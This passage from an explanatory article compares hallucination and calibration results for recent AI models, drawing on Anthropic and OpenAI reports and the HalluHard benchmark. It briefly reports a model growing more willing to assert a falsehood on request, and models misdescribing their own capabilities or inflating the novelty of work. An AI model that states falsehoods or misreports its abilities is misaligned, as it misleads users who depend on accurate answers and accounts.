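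The same model improved in other forms of honesty, inventing inputs less often than its predecessors in Anthropic's automated audits. Anthropic also describes hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. A model can evidently get better at reporting its inputs accurately while becoming more willing to assert a falsehood on request.

The system card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls Mythos 5.2 "poorly calibrated" about novelty because it overestimated how original small variations on existing work were. It also misjudged which technical details mattered most. These problems appeared when specialists used the model on difficult scientific tasks. Many still found it essential to their speed, as 13 of 16 participants on a task involving viruses that infect bacteria, and 14 of 16 on one involving rare earths,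 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Short factual questions can't detect errors of this kind. Judgements about novelty and importance have no reference answer, which makes them much harder to reward or penalize than answers about dates.

### What OpenAI reports

OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model has a hallucination rate of 4.2% on the company's private test, compared with 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate evaluation, Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misdescribe its own capabilities. OpenAI also describes Astra as better at asking a question when the answer could change the outcome, and at filling in routine gaps without asking.

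The hallucination figures changed several times around the launch. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement:

| Copy of the announcement | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol's rate ÷ Astra's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September, 2:23 pm | 4.2% | 12.2% | 2.9 |
| 3 September, 5:20 pm | 2% | 9.4% | 4.7 |
| 4 September | 4.2% | 12.2% | 2.9 |

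OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the version of the model, the software around it and the run. That much variation matters little for a score of 60%, but it could halve or double a rate of 4%. Astra did better than Sol in every copy, so the direction of the change is fairly certain, though its size is not.

Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that Astra's system card gives "barely any details" about the test, not even the number of questions. A rate of 4.2% would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points with 100 questions, and a little over 1 point with 1,000. The announcement also reports each model's best result at any reasoning setting, so a user at another setting may see more errors.

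OpenAI's 4.2% and Gemini 4 Carbon's 4% on AA-Omniscience look alike but aren't comparable, because the questions differ and the denominators may too.

### Longer conversations and web search

Most people can ask a model to search the web, and many ask follow-up questions. *HalluHard* (2026) tests both uses with 950 conversations about law, research, medicine and programming. An early mistake in a conversation can lead to others, because the model may base later replies on its own false statement.

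An automated judge grades the replies by following the model's citations and reading the full text of the sources, including PDFs. It can therefore check whether a source exists and whether it supports the claim. The study of fabricated citations in open models checked only whether the sources existed.

Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in around 60% of cases without web search and in more than 30% with it. GPT-5.2-thinking hallucinated in about 30% with search. Even with search, Opus 4.5's rate would be unacceptable in legal or medical work. The errors that remain with search fit Kalai and colleagues' argument that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. A model may also misread what it finds.

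Errors can add up quickly over a conversation. If 30% of replies contained a hallucination and the errors were independent, a conversation with three replies would have a 66% chance of containing at least one. If one error leads to another, the errors would be concentrated in fewer conversations. *HalluHard* found that the hallucination rate depends on how far into the conversation a reply comes, the model's capability, how much the model reasons, and the type of material involved.

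Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 are older than the models that lead AA-Omniscience. Their results show that giving good short answers from memory and giving reliable long answers with sources are separate skills, but don't show how Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra would do in the same conversations.

### What do the scores say about training?

A model's hallucination rate can fall because the model knows more, even if its developer didn't train it to admit doubt. Fable 5.1 had 67% right, 24% wrong and 9% neither. If it learned the answers to half of the questions it got wrong, it would have 79% right, 12% wrong and 9% neither, the same figures as Fable 5.2. Its hallucination rate would fall from 73% to 57%, although it would say "I don't know" no more often than before. The two models answered different sets of questions, so this doesn't prove what happened, but the rate could have fallen without a reward for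 abstaining.

Another possible cause is that a model starts answering at a lower level of confidence. This is the simplest explanation for why right and wrong answers both increased and abstentions fell from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1. A change in either the rewards or the example responses used for fine-tuning could have this effect.

Anthropic's public descriptions of its training are too general to decide between these. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes post-training and fine-tuning meant to produce an assistant that follows the values in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how it wants the model to behave. The Mythos Preview card describes that model's training in almost the same words, although it includes separate tests for factual questions, false premises, missing inputs and honesty under pressure. Mowshowitz found no meaningful difference in the training summary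 for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. *Behold Mythos!*, an article about the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lists their training data and methods as undisclosed.

OpenAI's researchers have argued for penalizing wrong answers more than abstentions, and the company has released a model, GPT-5-mini, that abstains often on SimpleQA. But OpenAI doesn't say in its Astra announcement whether it trained Astra with a ternary reward, a calibration reward or neither. It lists the hallucination rates in a table of results and attributes the model as a whole to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment.

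Gemini 4 Carbon's score looks most like the result of training for abstention, since the model answers at most 4% of all questions wrongly and leaves at least a third without a fully right answer. But the score can't be attributed to any one of the methods described earlier, because several could produce this pattern. These include a penalty for errors, fine-tuning on examples of "I don't know", and a program added after training that withholds answers below a confidence threshold.

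To identify the cause, a developer would have to train two copies of a model that differ only in the reward, then publish how often each one answers correctly, answers wrongly and abstains. Wei and colleagues did this with TruthRL, and Damani and colleagues made a similar comparison for stated confidence. Both studies used models far smaller than those at the top of the leaderboard.
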